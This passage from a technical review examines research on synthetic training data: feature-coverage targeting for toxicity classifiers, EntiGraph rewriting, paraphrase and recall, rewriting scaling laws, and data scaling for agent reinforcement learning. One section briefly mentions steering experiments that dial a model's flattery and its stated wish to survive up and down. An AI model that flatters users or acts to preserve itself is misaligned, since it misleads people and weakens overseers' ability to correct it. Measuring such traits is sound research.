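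This is one of the cleanest comparisons of its kind because the task, the generator and the number of examples all stay the same. Li and colleagues call coverage the main driver of the gains, but their results only partly support this. The score was 38.97 without any synthetic examples, so about two-thirds of the total improvement was already present at 30 per cent coverage, perhaps because a few dozen examples are enough to teach the model what counts as toxic. The choice of generator also mattered. When GPT-4o mini wrote the examples instead of Llama, the score was 44.90, which is lower than the score from Llama's examples at 30 per cent coverage.

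The kind of training probably favoured coverage as well. In this experiment, Li and colleagues trained only the *classifier head*, the final layer that turns the model's activations into a toxicity score, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose the head gives an example with activations $h$ a probability $p$ of being toxic, and the right label is $y$ (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless). The loss gradient for the head's weights is $(p-y)\,h$. By the dot-product rule, a training step on this example changes the loss on another one in proportion to

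$$(p-y)(p'-y')\; h \cdot h'.$$

We can write both sets of activations as sums of features. If the features' directions were all at right angles and of length 1, $h \cdot h'$ would be $\sum_i z_i z'_i$, which depends only on features active in both examples. Training on a burglary question would then help with other burglary questions but not with questions about drug dealing, unless the two shared another feature. In this simplified setting, covering more features is nearly the same as having more varied gradients. Real features overlap somewhat, though, and the head normally takes its input from a later layer than the autoencoder does.

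It also suggests why one example per feature can be enough. Llama already represents burglary separately from other subjects, so it only has to learn to classify questions about burglary as toxic. This explanation doesn't extend to learning a new method of solving problems.

### Results on four tasks

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained the toxicity and reward models more fully, with *LoRA*, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights throughout the model. Their rivals were seven other ways of generating data, each with the same number of examples. MAGPIE gives an assistant model an empty prompt and lets it write both the user's question and the answer. SynAlign tries to match the distribution of real examples. The fourth task, behaviour steering, measures how far one can turn a model's flattery or its stated wish to survive up and down:

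| Method | Toxicity | Reward modelling | Steering: flattery | Steering: survival | Instructions, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97 | 62.90 | 16.67 | −2.00 | 1.80 |
| MAGPIE | 44.18 | 72.75 | 5.33 | 16.67 | 6.65 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.11 | 70.73 | 16.67 | 16.00 | 8.94 |
| SynAlign | 58.83 | 70.69 | 21.33 | 0.00 | 11.06 |
| Targeted features | 62.60 | 76.22 | 40.67 | 40.00 | 21.26 |

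Targeting missing features gave the best result in every column. Its lead is clearest for instructions. For toxicity, its lead of 3.8 points over SynAlign is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 4 points for both methods. The steering results are weak evidence about training data, because they come from only three synthetic examples and the model's weights were not trained. Instead, Li and colleagues used the examples to compute a direction and added it to the model's activations.

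Two further comparisons on the toxicity task help explain the gain. Clustering raw activations and covering the clusters, without an autoencoder, gave a score of 45.57. Writing examples for randomly chosen autoencoder features gave 50.61, about halfway between the baseline and the full method. The remaining 12 points come from choosing features that are both relevant and missing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each property contributes.

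Across the methods' datasets, FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with the toxicity score, compared with 0.37 for average embedding distance and −0.58 for the share of distinct words. On the other tasks, FAC's correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. These correlations don't show how much variety contributes and how much being on topic does, because FAC depends on both. A large and varied collection of harmless questions would activate few toxic features, and would also be poor training for detecting toxicity.

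The correlations also come from few datasets. If they were calculated across the eight methods, the approximate 95 per cent interval is 0.74 to 0.99 for toxicity and 0.03 to 0.95 for instructions. One of the eight is Li and colleagues' own method, designed to raise FAC. The experiment that varied coverage directly is much better evidence than these correlations.

### Two thousand examples against 300,000

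The title *Less is Enough* refers mainly to a result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo compares the student's answers with its own, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the student wins. On the project page, Li and colleagues report a win rate of 21.4 per cent after training on 2,000 targeted examples, and 24.1 per cent for MAGPIE with 300,000. With 805 instructions, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so it is fair to call them comparable. However, the MAGPIE figure comes from the MAGPIE paper, and the two students may have differed in more than their training data.

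MAGPIE's size does seem to have helped. In the equal-size comparison, 2,000 of its examples gave a win rate of only 6.65 per cent. If the training was similar enough to compare, the other 298,000 examples added about 17 points. Such a gain is expected with untargeted sampling, because rare kinds of example turn up only in large datasets.

Li and colleagues also divide the win rate by the number of examples in thousands, which gives 10.63 for their dataset and 0.08 for MAGPIE's. This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference, because it falls as any dataset grows. A set of 2,000 MAGPIE examples would score 3.3.

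The method also needs data beyond the few training examples it produces. To write 200 toxicity examples, Li and colleagues needed a reference set of 8,637 examples, and they had to train an autoencoder first. They reasonably point out that one autoencoder can serve many tasks, but each new task still needs a reference set.

### What the list can leave out

Like the transport costs in the GSM8K experiment, FAC can't reveal a gap in a dataset if the reference has the same gap. If nobody in the reference conversations asks about forging documents, forgery isn't on the list, and a dataset can reach full coverage without it. The list also can't include a skill that the model entirely lacks, because the model has no feature for it.

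Li and colleagues tried a second round of generation with an already trained toxicity model that scored 61.08. They found 113 features that were still missing and trained the model further on new examples of them, and the score rose to 64.18. They did not train a comparison model on the same number of extra examples of features already covered, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

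The list also depends on GPT-4o mini's judgement. Two graduate-level annotators checked samples of the features it had accepted for three of the tasks, and both judged the feature relevant in 84 to 86 per cent of cases. They did not check the features it had rejected, so the share of relevant features missing from the list is unknown. Some accepted features are questionable. One that GPT-4o mini counted as relevant to a model's survival instinct activates on insults such as "How incompetent are you?", and one for following instructions activates on lists of ingredients.

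Moderate errors of this kind may do little harm. When Li and colleagues reversed a fifth of the relevance judgements, the toxicity score fell from 62.60 to 59.69. Replacing a fifth of the feature summaries with unrelated ones lowered it to 58.85. They note that even the lower of these scores is better than every rival method's, though the margin over the closest rival is only 0.02 points.

Maths and code are the harder test. Li and colleagues trained three models on data for missing features and describe the results as preliminary:

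| Student model | GSM8K before (%) | Gain (points) | LiveCodeBench before (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8 billion weights) | 83.8 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 0 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 60.7 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2 (7 billion) | 85.3 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 0.8 |

The GSM8K gains are about as large as the sampling error of a single score. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 131 programming problems. If that was the test's size, the three models solved zero, two and one more problems than before.

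Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on circuits spread over several layers, while their autoencoder reads only one. Another reason could be that FAC records each feature's highest value anywhere in the text and ignores the order of the tokens. A solution that doubles a number and then subtracts five could activate the same features as one that subtracts five and then doubles, even though a student has to learn when to use each order. The count may work better when the useful variety lies in what a text mentions than when it lies in how the steps fit together.

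### Features or gradients

Li and colleagues object to gradient measures because the gradients come from one model at one stage of training, and may not suit a model of another design or size. The concern is legitimate, since G-Vendi predicted students' scores less well with one of the proxies that Jung and colleagues tried. But FAC has a similar limitation, because its features come from one layer of one model.

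To show that their approach works across models, Li and colleagues trained three models on one toxicity dataset built using Llama's features. Scores rose by 10 points for Llama, 20 for Mistral and 17 for Qwen. Qwen improved more with data based on Llama's features than with data based on its own. They infer that the models share a feature space. A simpler explanation is that questions about theft and drug dealing are useful examples for any toxicity classifier, however it represents them internally. The same text can therefore help different models even if they don't share features, and this also applies to text chosen by gradients.

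They compare their method directly with Prismatic Synthesis, the generation loop of Jung and colleagues, which did worse on every task in the table above. The comparison is fair in that both methods had the same number of examples, but the loop only targets sparse areas in its own pool and has no list of what the task requires. With one cluster per hundred examples, as in the original recipe, a toxicity dataset of 200 examples would have two clusters, and the three steering examples could not be usefully clustered.

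The result is good evidence that a developer who can train on only a few hundred examples, and has a suitable reference set, should target the gaps in feature coverage. It doesn't show that feature coverage predicts a student's performance better than gradient diversity does. Li and colleagues compared FAC with ten other measures of their toxicity datasets, but not with G-Vendi, which measures gradient diversity. On maths, where Jung and colleagues had their strongest evidence, Li and colleagues reported only the scores before and after applying their own method.

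## Rewriting a small set of documents: when repetition helps

Rewriting a few documents many times can teach a model what they contain, even though rewriting a few maths problems a thousand times taught student models little. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to answer questions from memory about 265 articles and short books, which ranged from science fiction to journalism and totalled 1.3 million tokens. Training the model on the texts themselves lowered its score, but training it on 455 million tokens of synthetic discussion of them raised the score a great deal.

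### Discussing two entities at a time

The EntiGraph method uses two prompts. In response to the first, the generator, GPT-4 Turbo, lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. The second contains the document again with two or three of these entities, and the generator describes how they are related. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the developer can make thousands of different prompts from it instead of relying on the generator to vary its output by itself.

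The student was Llama 3 8B, a base model. It learned by *continued pretraining*, which is ordinary next-token prediction on new text, with some general text mixed in to prevent forgetting. The test had 4,609 questions with four options each, and each question named the article it was about:

| Model | Text available during the test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | None | 56.2 |
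| GPT-4 | None | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | Retrieved passages | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | The whole article | 86.1 |

The synthetic text gave the student about four-fifths of the gain it would have got from looking up passages. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, and scores were still rising at 455 million tokens.

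Yang and colleagues also tested plain paraphrase by having GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly rephrase every article with three prompts, for easy, medium and hard versions. Scores rose more slowly than with EntiGraph, so they stopped at 38 million tokens. The two methods can therefore be compared directly only up to a twelfth of the EntiGraph corpus's size, and nobody knows how high scores would have risen with more paraphrases.

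The student probably did not learn only from GPT-4's knowledge, since it scored higher than GPT-4 did without the articles. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that restates the work, reports a better test, in which the generator was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of the student's own size. Scores were lower than with GPT-4 Turbo but rose at the same rate, and after 334 million tokens the student again passed GPT-4's score of 51.3. The small generator's paraphrases again did worse than its EntiGraph text.

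Wording doesn't seem to explain the advantage over paraphrase. Yang counted how many four-token sequences in the synthetic text also appeared in the source article, and found 3.7 per cent for EntiGraph and 3.0 per cent for the paraphrases. The two were about equally far from the original wording. (This doesn't measure how much the synthetic texts repeated each other, which may have been worse for the paraphrases.)

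Interpretation may explain part of EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrasing. In a sample of 150 EntiGraph sentences, 53 per cent were subjective, and the article supported 94 per cent of the rest. So the text added few false facts, but about half of it was commentary on how things in the story relate. Many of the test questions require this kind of interpretation, such as working out what an author thinks about something. A paraphrase prompt doesn't include an instruction to interpret the text.

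### A model of the growth curve

Yang and colleagues explain the curve with a simple model in which training only stores what the text states. A student trained on the source stores exactly the relations between entities that the source states. Each synthetic text starts from an ordered pair of entities drawn at random. If a chain of relations stated in the source leads from the first entity to the second, the text states how the first is related to every entity along the chain, and the student stores these relations too. Otherwise, the text adds nothing.

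Random drawing alone makes the gains shrink. Thirty entities give $30 \times 29 = 870$ ordered pairs. As with the 100 types of maths problem earlier, the expected share of pairs covered after $t$ draws is $1-(1-1/870)^t$, which is about 63 per cent after 870 draws and about 95 per cent after 2,610. Another 2,610 draws would add only about 41 pairs.

Now suppose that the entities are 30 generations of a family, and the source states only that each person is the parent of the next. These 29 statements imply 406 more relations, such as grandparent and great-grandparent. In the model, a text about the first and thirtieth generations also writes out how the first is related to all those in between. The relation between the first and third generations therefore appears in 28 of the 870 possible texts, but the one between the first and thirtieth appears in only one:

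| Synthetic texts | Pairs drawn at least once (of 870) | Unstated relations written out (of 406) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 39 |
| 87 | 83 | 225 |
| 870 | 550 | 390 |
| 2,610 | 827 | 405 |

Every relation follows its own exponential curve, and the student's total is their sum. Yang and colleagues write the share of pairs that the student knows after $t$ texts as approximately

$$p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1-a_k)^t\Big).$$

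Here $p$ is the share of pairs whose relation the source states, $C$ is the share that chains of stated relations can connect, and $\mu_k$ is the fraction of those connectable pairs that a random text reveals with probability $a_k$. Growth is fast at first, slows once only the rarely revealed relations are left, and then stops.

The ceiling depends on how the source document's relations connect its entities, and it is lower when the document states few relations. In the family example, half of the 870 ordered pairs run from a descendant back to an ancestor. These count as unconnected in the model, so the student can learn at most 435 pairs. If the stated relations link entities at random, then by the paper's formula the ceiling is about 88 per cent of pairs when each entity has three outgoing relations on average, and about 34 per cent when it has one and a half.

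The formula fits the measured scores closely, but this is weak support, because a sum of many exponentials can fit almost any curve that rises and slows down. Yang and colleagues say the logarithm in the middle phase is not the only function that would satisfy their bounds. The formula also predicts that scores will level off, which the measured scores had not yet done. A real student model surely generalises a little beyond its training text. The useful part is the explanation of why text without new facts can help, which doesn't depend on the exact curve.

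### Rewording and recall

The EntiGraph model assumes that a student can use any relation it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that this assumption can fail completely. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

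With one biography per person, the models could recite the text but hardly answer any questions. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings didn't fix this. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023) gives an average accuracy of 9.7 per cent. When each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different words, with the sentences in random order, accuracy was above 96.6 per cent.

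To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the facts from the models' activations. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could predict nearly all of a person's facts from the activations at the name. In models trained on one biography per person, the facts were spread over the other words of the text. A question contains the name but not the rest of the biography, so only facts stored with the name are easy to retrieve.

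Fixed sentence order probably encourages the second kind of storage. If the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and subject, the model can learn to predict it from that combination. When the employer sometimes comes right after the name, the model has to predict it from the name alone.

Training on varied biographies of some people also raised the models' accuracy for people who had only one biography. Besides the individual facts, the models learned a way of storing facts that carried over to those people.

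Including questions and answers in the original training mix can also help. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this for about half of the people, instead of saving the questions for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half was 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person. Apparently the models needed either varied texts or early questions to learn to link facts to names.

These small models were trained only on invented biographies, so we shouldn't expect the same near-total failure from a model like Llama 3, whose training data already describes many people in many different wordings. The kind of question also matters. Five rewordings were enough for the biography questions, which ask for facts the text states outright. Paraphrase helped less with the 265 articles, perhaps because many of the questions about them ask how parts of a text fit together.

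### Repeating or rewriting scarce text

Developers now rewrite pretraining data on a large scale. Good web text is limited, and a developer with spare computing power can either make more passes over the same documents or generate rewritten versions to train on. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the two options in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, with total compute held equal, including the compute used to generate the rewrites.

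The experiment used a fixed corpus of 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. The rewriter was the same size as the student, up to 3 billion weights, and had been pretrained on the same corpus. It was then trained to follow instructions on a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents. The rewriter turned each page into a maths explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. Because it had hardly any outside knowledge, this is about as clean a test as possible of the effect of rearranging text.

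When the 3-billion-weight student trained only on the original pages, its loss on general text began to rise after three passes. A mix of originals and rewrites did better, and the best share of rewrites grew with the computing budget. With enough computing for 3 passes over the originals, the best mix tested had 13 per cent rewrites. With enough for 24 passes, it had 71 per cent. A rewritten token takes about two-thirds more computing than an original one in this setup. By the paper's formula, the smaller budget therefore covered 2.4 passes over the originals and rewrites about a third as long as the corpus, while the larger one covered 4.8 passes and rewrites 11.5 times as long as the corpus. Eight times the computing only doubled the repetition, because most of the extra went into new versions.

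The scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted shows why. For a model with $N$ weights, $D$ training tokens, $T$ tokens of original text and a share $R$ of rewrites, it predicts a loss of

$$\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E(R) + P(1-R)^s \max\Big(0, \frac{(1-R)D}{T} - 1\Big).$$

The first two terms fall as the model and the dataset grow. $E(R)$ reflects how well the mix matches the test text, and too many rewrites can make the match worse. The last term penalises every pass over the originals after the first. With 50 billion training tokens and no rewrites, the student makes ten passes over the corpus, nine of them penalised. If half the tokens are rewrites, it makes five passes, four of them penalised. The factor $(1-R)^s$ shrinks the penalty further. At larger budgets the penalty for repetition grows, while the mismatch at a given share of rewrites stays the same, so more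 rewriting helps.

Rewrites helped with maths and code at every training budget. On general question answering, the originals alone did slightly better up to a budget of six passes, and rewrites did better only after that. For that task, a developer who can train for only a few passes may be better off repeating the originals.

Yang's thesis reports a similar experiment that replaced some of the repetition with synthetic documents. Yang paired related documents from the corpus and trained a model to write the second document when given the first, with no stronger model as a teacher. The students had 3 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens in total. Students trained on twenty passes over 10 billion tokens averaged 47.7 per cent on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the passes with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average to 50.0, while training on 200 billion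 different real tokens raised it to 53.2. The synthetic documents closed about 42 per cent of the gap between repetition and fresh text. In a larger run, with a 6-billion-weight student and a trillion training tokens, they closed 58 per cent.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures the gain in effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would give the same performance. Its synthetic data provided 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition, and 3.0 times as many as an earlier method of rephrasing web pages. The method of rewriting therefore matters a lot, even when the source is the same.

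*BeyondWeb* (2025), a company's study of rewriting at the scale of trillions of tokens, found that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict how useful its text was, and that careless rewriting could do harm. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested rewrites in the style of high-quality reference text and in question-and-answer form. As Roberts and colleagues summarise its results, the best mixes were about 30 per cent synthetic, and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text.

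It is less clear whether rewriting keeps helping very large models. Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with the same meaning have more similar gradients in more capable models, which suggests that paraphrases lose value as student models grow. Qin and colleagues projected from a scaling study that paraphrases would stop helping students above 7 billion weights. But when Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-weight student on a mix with 32 per cent rewrites, from a collection by Niklaus and colleagues, its loss on general text was lower than without rewrites (0.983 against 1.061 bits per byte).

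But this run had plenty of original text, and its rewriter was a separate model that had trained on a lot of code and maths. About a third of the average improvement came from one of the 16 test sources, a collection of programming languages, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On Wikipedia text, it fell only from 0.726 to 0.716. Much of the gain may have come from the rewriter's own knowledge. The experiments in which rewriter and student shared one small corpus used models with at most 3 billion weights, so they can't answer the question either.

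### What processing data cannot add

A theorem from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, seems to rule out such gains altogether. Let $W$ be what someone wants to learn about, $X$ some data on it, and $Y$ a text made from $X$ with no other access to $W$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. There are two ways to split up what $X$ and $Y$ together reveal about $W$:

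$$I(W;X) + I(W;Y \mid X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X \mid Y).$$

Anyone who has $X$ learns nothing more about $W$ from $Y$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative. It follows that

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X).$$

Rewriting a source can't supply information that the source lacks. If a story never gives a character's birthplace, 455 million tokens about the story can't reveal it, though a generator may well invent one. Processing can also lose information, for example when repeated retraining removes rare cases.

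The theorem applies only to closed pipelines, as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* stresses, meaning those in which $Y$ depends on $W$ through $X$ alone. An outside checker opens a pipeline, and so does a generator with relevant knowledge of its own. The generator's random choices don't, because they are unrelated to $W$. GPT-4 Turbo had been trained on far more than the 265 articles, so EntiGraph's pipeline was not closed. The shared-corpus experiment of Roberts and colleagues was much closer to closed, and rewriting still helped.

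The main reason is that mutual information does not measure the work needed to use the information. The 29 parent statements and the full list of 435 family relations contain the same information, since anyone can work out either from the other. A student that only stores what it reads can answer 29 questions after reading the statements but 435 after reading the list, because the generator has already worked out the relations. A student with unlimited computation would gain nothing from the list, but real students have limited training steps and limited computation per token.

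Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into a measure of what a limited learner can extract from data. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, take the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that the learner can pick up. The second term is what still looks random to it. Exact copies add almost nothing to either, because a short instruction to repeat accounts for them.

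Finzi and colleagues use a simple system to show that computation can create such structure. The system is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to each random starting row and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the last row contains no new information in the usual sense.

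All three datasets took the same amount of processing to make, but how much the models could learn from them depended on the rule. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the final row perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and this data had the highest epiplexity. By analogy, paraphrasing may be too simple a transformation to teach much and scrambled text may be too hard to learn from, while relations worked out from several passages could lie in between. However, Finzi and colleagues didn't measure rewritten documents, and they note that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

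## Agent training: new worlds, new tasks or more attempts

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code, calling an app's functions or browsing a website. A developer who trains one by reinforcement learning can enlarge the training data in three ways: build another environment, write another task, or have the agent attempt an existing task again. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that a synthetic environment costs about \$4.10, a synthetic task 18 cents and an attempt, or *rollout*, 2 cents. These researchers (a different team from the one that retrained models on X-ray reports) also tried to measure how much each option adds.

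### Three counts instead of one

He et al. count the environments, the tasks, and the average number of rollouts per task-environment pair. A task can run in more than one environment, and in their maths and code experiments the average was about 41 environments per task.

Counting environments requires a rule for when two differ. One such rule compares the tools and the inputs they accept, the structure of the stored data, the effects of each tool call, and the checker's interface. Two environments that match on all of these count as one, even if their problem texts, random seeds or starting data differ. In maths and code, each environment is a server that runs Python for the agent. One server keeps variables between calls, another discards them, and a third cuts off printed output after 200 characters, so the agent has to read long results in pieces. A generator produced 2,048 such servers,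 but only 256 were distinct under this rule.

They drop any task whose embedding is too close to another's. Three annotators checked this rule by judging whether the tasks in each of 500 pairs needed materially different skills. The embedding rule matched the majority's judgement for 80 per cent of the pairs, and a rule that compares the tool calls in the reference solutions matched it for 87 per cent. Treating every task as different matched it for 68 per cent. By the tool-call rule, a set of 10,240 tasks contained 6,120 different ones.

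### Varying one count at a time

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on maths and code. Each experiment varied one count 32-fold and held the others fixed:

| Experiment | Environments | Tasks | Rollouts per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environments | 8 to 256 | 10,240 | 8 |
| More tasks | 256 | 320 to 10,240 | 8 |
| More rollouts | 256 | 10,240 | 1 to 32 |

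In the first two experiments, every run used 256,000 task-environment pairs, with eight rollouts per pair, and updated the weights 1,000 times. An agent with 8 environments visited each one 32,000 times, while an agent with 256 visited each one 1,000 times. Extra training therefore can't explain a better result with more environments. In the third experiment, the amount of training text grew with the number of rollouts.

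He and colleagues convert the success rate $p$ on held-out tests into a loss, $L = -\ln p$. A success rate of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 25 per cent gives 1.39. For each count $D$, they then fit

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty.$$

The first term is the part of the loss attributed to having too few environments, tasks or rollouts. Doubling $D$ multiplies this term by $2^{-\alpha}$. For the 8-billion-weight model, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts, so one doubling removes about 25, 16 and 7 per cent of the loss attributed to each. When the amount of text or computation was equalised, $\alpha$ for rollouts fell to 0.07 or 0.08. Environments had the largest exponent and rollouts the smallest in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain tested.

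These percentages apply to different amounts of loss. With 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 rollouts, the paper's fitted constants give a loss of about 0.35 from environments, 0.05 from tasks and 0.30 from rollouts. Doubling the environments would lower the loss by about 0.09, doubling the tasks by about 0.01 and doubling the rollouts by about 0.02. At this point, doubling the rollouts would help more than doubling the tasks, even though rollouts have the smaller exponent, because the agent already has so many tasks.

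A more serious problem is that two sets of results from He and colleagues are hard to reconcile. The slopes they compute directly from the losses, without a fitted curve, agree with the exponents. By the slope for that step, going from 128 to 256 environments should raise a success rate of 30.4 per cent to about 40. But in the runs they used to choose the fixed values, with the same model and domain, it rose only to 31.2 per cent. In those runs, quadrupling the environments from 64 to 256 added 3.1 percentage points and quadrupling the tasks to 10,240 added 3.0, so environments had practically no advantage. The paper claims only the order of the exponents, not their exact values, but these runs cast some doubt even on the order of environments and tasks.

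### When environments are few, more tasks do little

He and colleagues also varied environments and tasks together. When the agent had few environments, adding tasks barely improved its success on held-out tests. They conclude that a developer needs varied environments before varied tasks can help.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it handles the tools properly and solves the problem. If it handles the tools properly in 20 per cent of cases, improving its problem-solving from 60 to 70 per cent raises its success rate from 12 to 14 per cent. If it handles them properly in 90 per cent of cases, the same improvement raises its success rate from 54 to 63 per cent.

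This can't be the whole explanation. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so if nothing else were going on, the losses from too few environments and too few tasks would add up. A formula that adds them explained 93 per cent of the variation, and including a term for their interaction raised that to 98 per cent. The interaction may come from habits. An agent trained only on servers that keep variables in memory can learn to rely on this. Another thousand maths problems on the same servers would reinforce the habit, and the agent would still fail on a server that doesn't keep them.

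Other experiments also suggest that new tasks can't replace new tools. In *DIVE* (2026), agents trained on 12,000 tasks with varied tools did better on unfamiliar tool-use tests than agents trained on 48,000 research tasks that all used the same search and browsing tools. Adding more fixed-tool tasks could even widen the gap on most of those tests.

*RLVE* (2025) also rules out a shortage of tasks, because each of its environments is a program that can generate unlimited problems. Agents trained on more environments (1, 4, 16 or 256) still did better in unfamiliar ones. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues more generally that training on more tasks in one fixed environment doesn't optimise an agent's ability to adapt to others.

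### Worlds, structure and content

A new environment can differ from earlier ones greatly or only slightly. He et al. call the underlying software repository, website or app a *world*. Within one world, a developer can vary an environment's *structure*, for example by changing the tools or the format of test results, or keep the structure and change only the *content*, such as the random seed or the starting data.

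To compare worlds with structure, they kept the number of environments fixed and traded one for the other. An agent might train on one repository in 64 structural variants, or on eight repositories in eight variants each. The number of tasks, the rollouts and the computing stayed the same. The tests for software and apps used repositories or apps that the agent had not seen in training, while the web tests used new tasks on the same sites:

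| Worlds × variants of each | Software, success (%) | Apps, success (%) | Web, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 28.5 |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1 | 36.5 | – |

More worlds helped at every step. This is the paper's most convincing result, because it compares datasets of equal size directly and doesn't depend on a fitted curve. But the gains shrank quickly, and the last one in software is so small that the two error ranges touch. Having fewer variants per world also hurts performance. If the fitted exponents for worlds and structure are right, the next step, from eight repositories with eight variants each to 16 with four each, would make performance slightly worse.

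The fitted exponents are:

| What grows | Where measured | Exponent | Loss removed by one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Software, web and apps | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structure, with several worlds | Software, web and apps | 0.28 | 18% |
| Structure, with only one world | Maths and code | 0.41 | 25% |
| Content, with structure fixed | Maths and code | 0.07 | 5% |

The maths and code domain has only one world, the Python server, so the headline exponent of 0.41 for environments measures only the effect of structure. With several worlds, structure helped about as much as new tasks, which had an exponent of 0.21 to 0.28. Outside maths and code, then, the advantage of environments over tasks comes mainly from new worlds.

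In the control, shown in the last row of the table, He and colleagues kept the structure fixed and increased the number of random seeds from 8 to 256, which is like rewriting a maths problem with new names and numbers. A naive count would treat this as 32 times as many environments. By the fitted exponent, it removes 22 per cent of the loss attributed to environments, whereas 32 times as many structures remove 76 per cent. New seeds thus helped about as much as more attempts at the same tasks.

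The control varied only the seeds, so it does not show that new problems are worthless. The exponent for tasks suggests that new problems help, but the paper is inconsistent about how to classify them. It gives a new maths problem as an example of content in one place and of a new task in another.

The environment generator combines four features, such as the family of tools and the format of the checker's output, with 4, 4, 3 and 8 options, giving 384 possible structures. In a further experiment, a set of 16 environments that contained every option at least once gave a success rate of 27.8 per cent. A set of 48 that contained every pair of options gave 31.6 per cent, and a larger sample of 256 gave 34.5 per cent. Combinations of options apparently mattered too, so a developer who measured only the coverage of single options would have seen no reason to build more than the first 16 environments.

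Combining services also makes it easy to inflate the number of environments. *CompoWorld* (2026) builds each environment by joining several services from a library, so the number of possible environments grows roughly as $n^K/K!$ for $n$ services joined $K$ at a time. Fifty services joined three at a time give 19,600 environments, but an agent trained on all of them has seen only fifty services. Most of this growth is probably what He and colleagues would call new structure, with few new worlds.

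### The discount on synthetic data

He and colleagues then used their curves to price synthetic data. If $D_r$ real items and $D_s$ synthetic ones give the same result as $D_r + \kappa D_s$ real ones, then $\kappa$ is what a synthetic item is worth. They compared nine published methods on maths and code, with the same generator for all of them. In an even mix of real and synthetic data, one representative method of each kind gave these values:

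| Synthetic item | Worth of one item ($\kappa$) | 100 real plus 100 synthetic equal | Ratio at which success fell 5% below real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 171 real | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.54 | 154 real | 3.4 |
| Rollouts | 0.34 | 134 real | 1.4 |

The last column gives the number of synthetic items per real one. As this ratio grew, success first rose above the level for real data alone, then eventually fell below it. With synthetic environments, success peaked at a ratio of 2.4. Synthetic rollouts did harm much sooner, at a ratio of 1.4.

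The proposed explanation is that some synthetic items get more checks than others. An interpreter runs an environment's code at every step, so many faults show up immediately. A synthetic task needs only an answer that the checker can verify, so it can still be too easy or unlike anything a user would ask. A synthetic rollout comes from the model itself and reinforces what the model already tends to do, much as in model collapse. Consistent with this explanation, the embeddings of synthetic rollouts drifted from the real ones fastest as the ratio grew, and those of synthetic environments slowest.

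The meaning of "real" in this comparison is less clear, because the maths problems in this domain were also synthetic and the 256 environments came from a generator. The ratios therefore seem to compare additional synthetic data with an earlier synthetic set that was presumably better filtered. The ratios are also rough. For tasks, the paper reports that success falls to 5 per cent below the baseline at a ratio of 3.4 but crosses the baseline only at 4.0, which is impossible on a falling curve. The large difference between environments and rollouts is more believable than any individual ratio.

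### Spending a fixed budget

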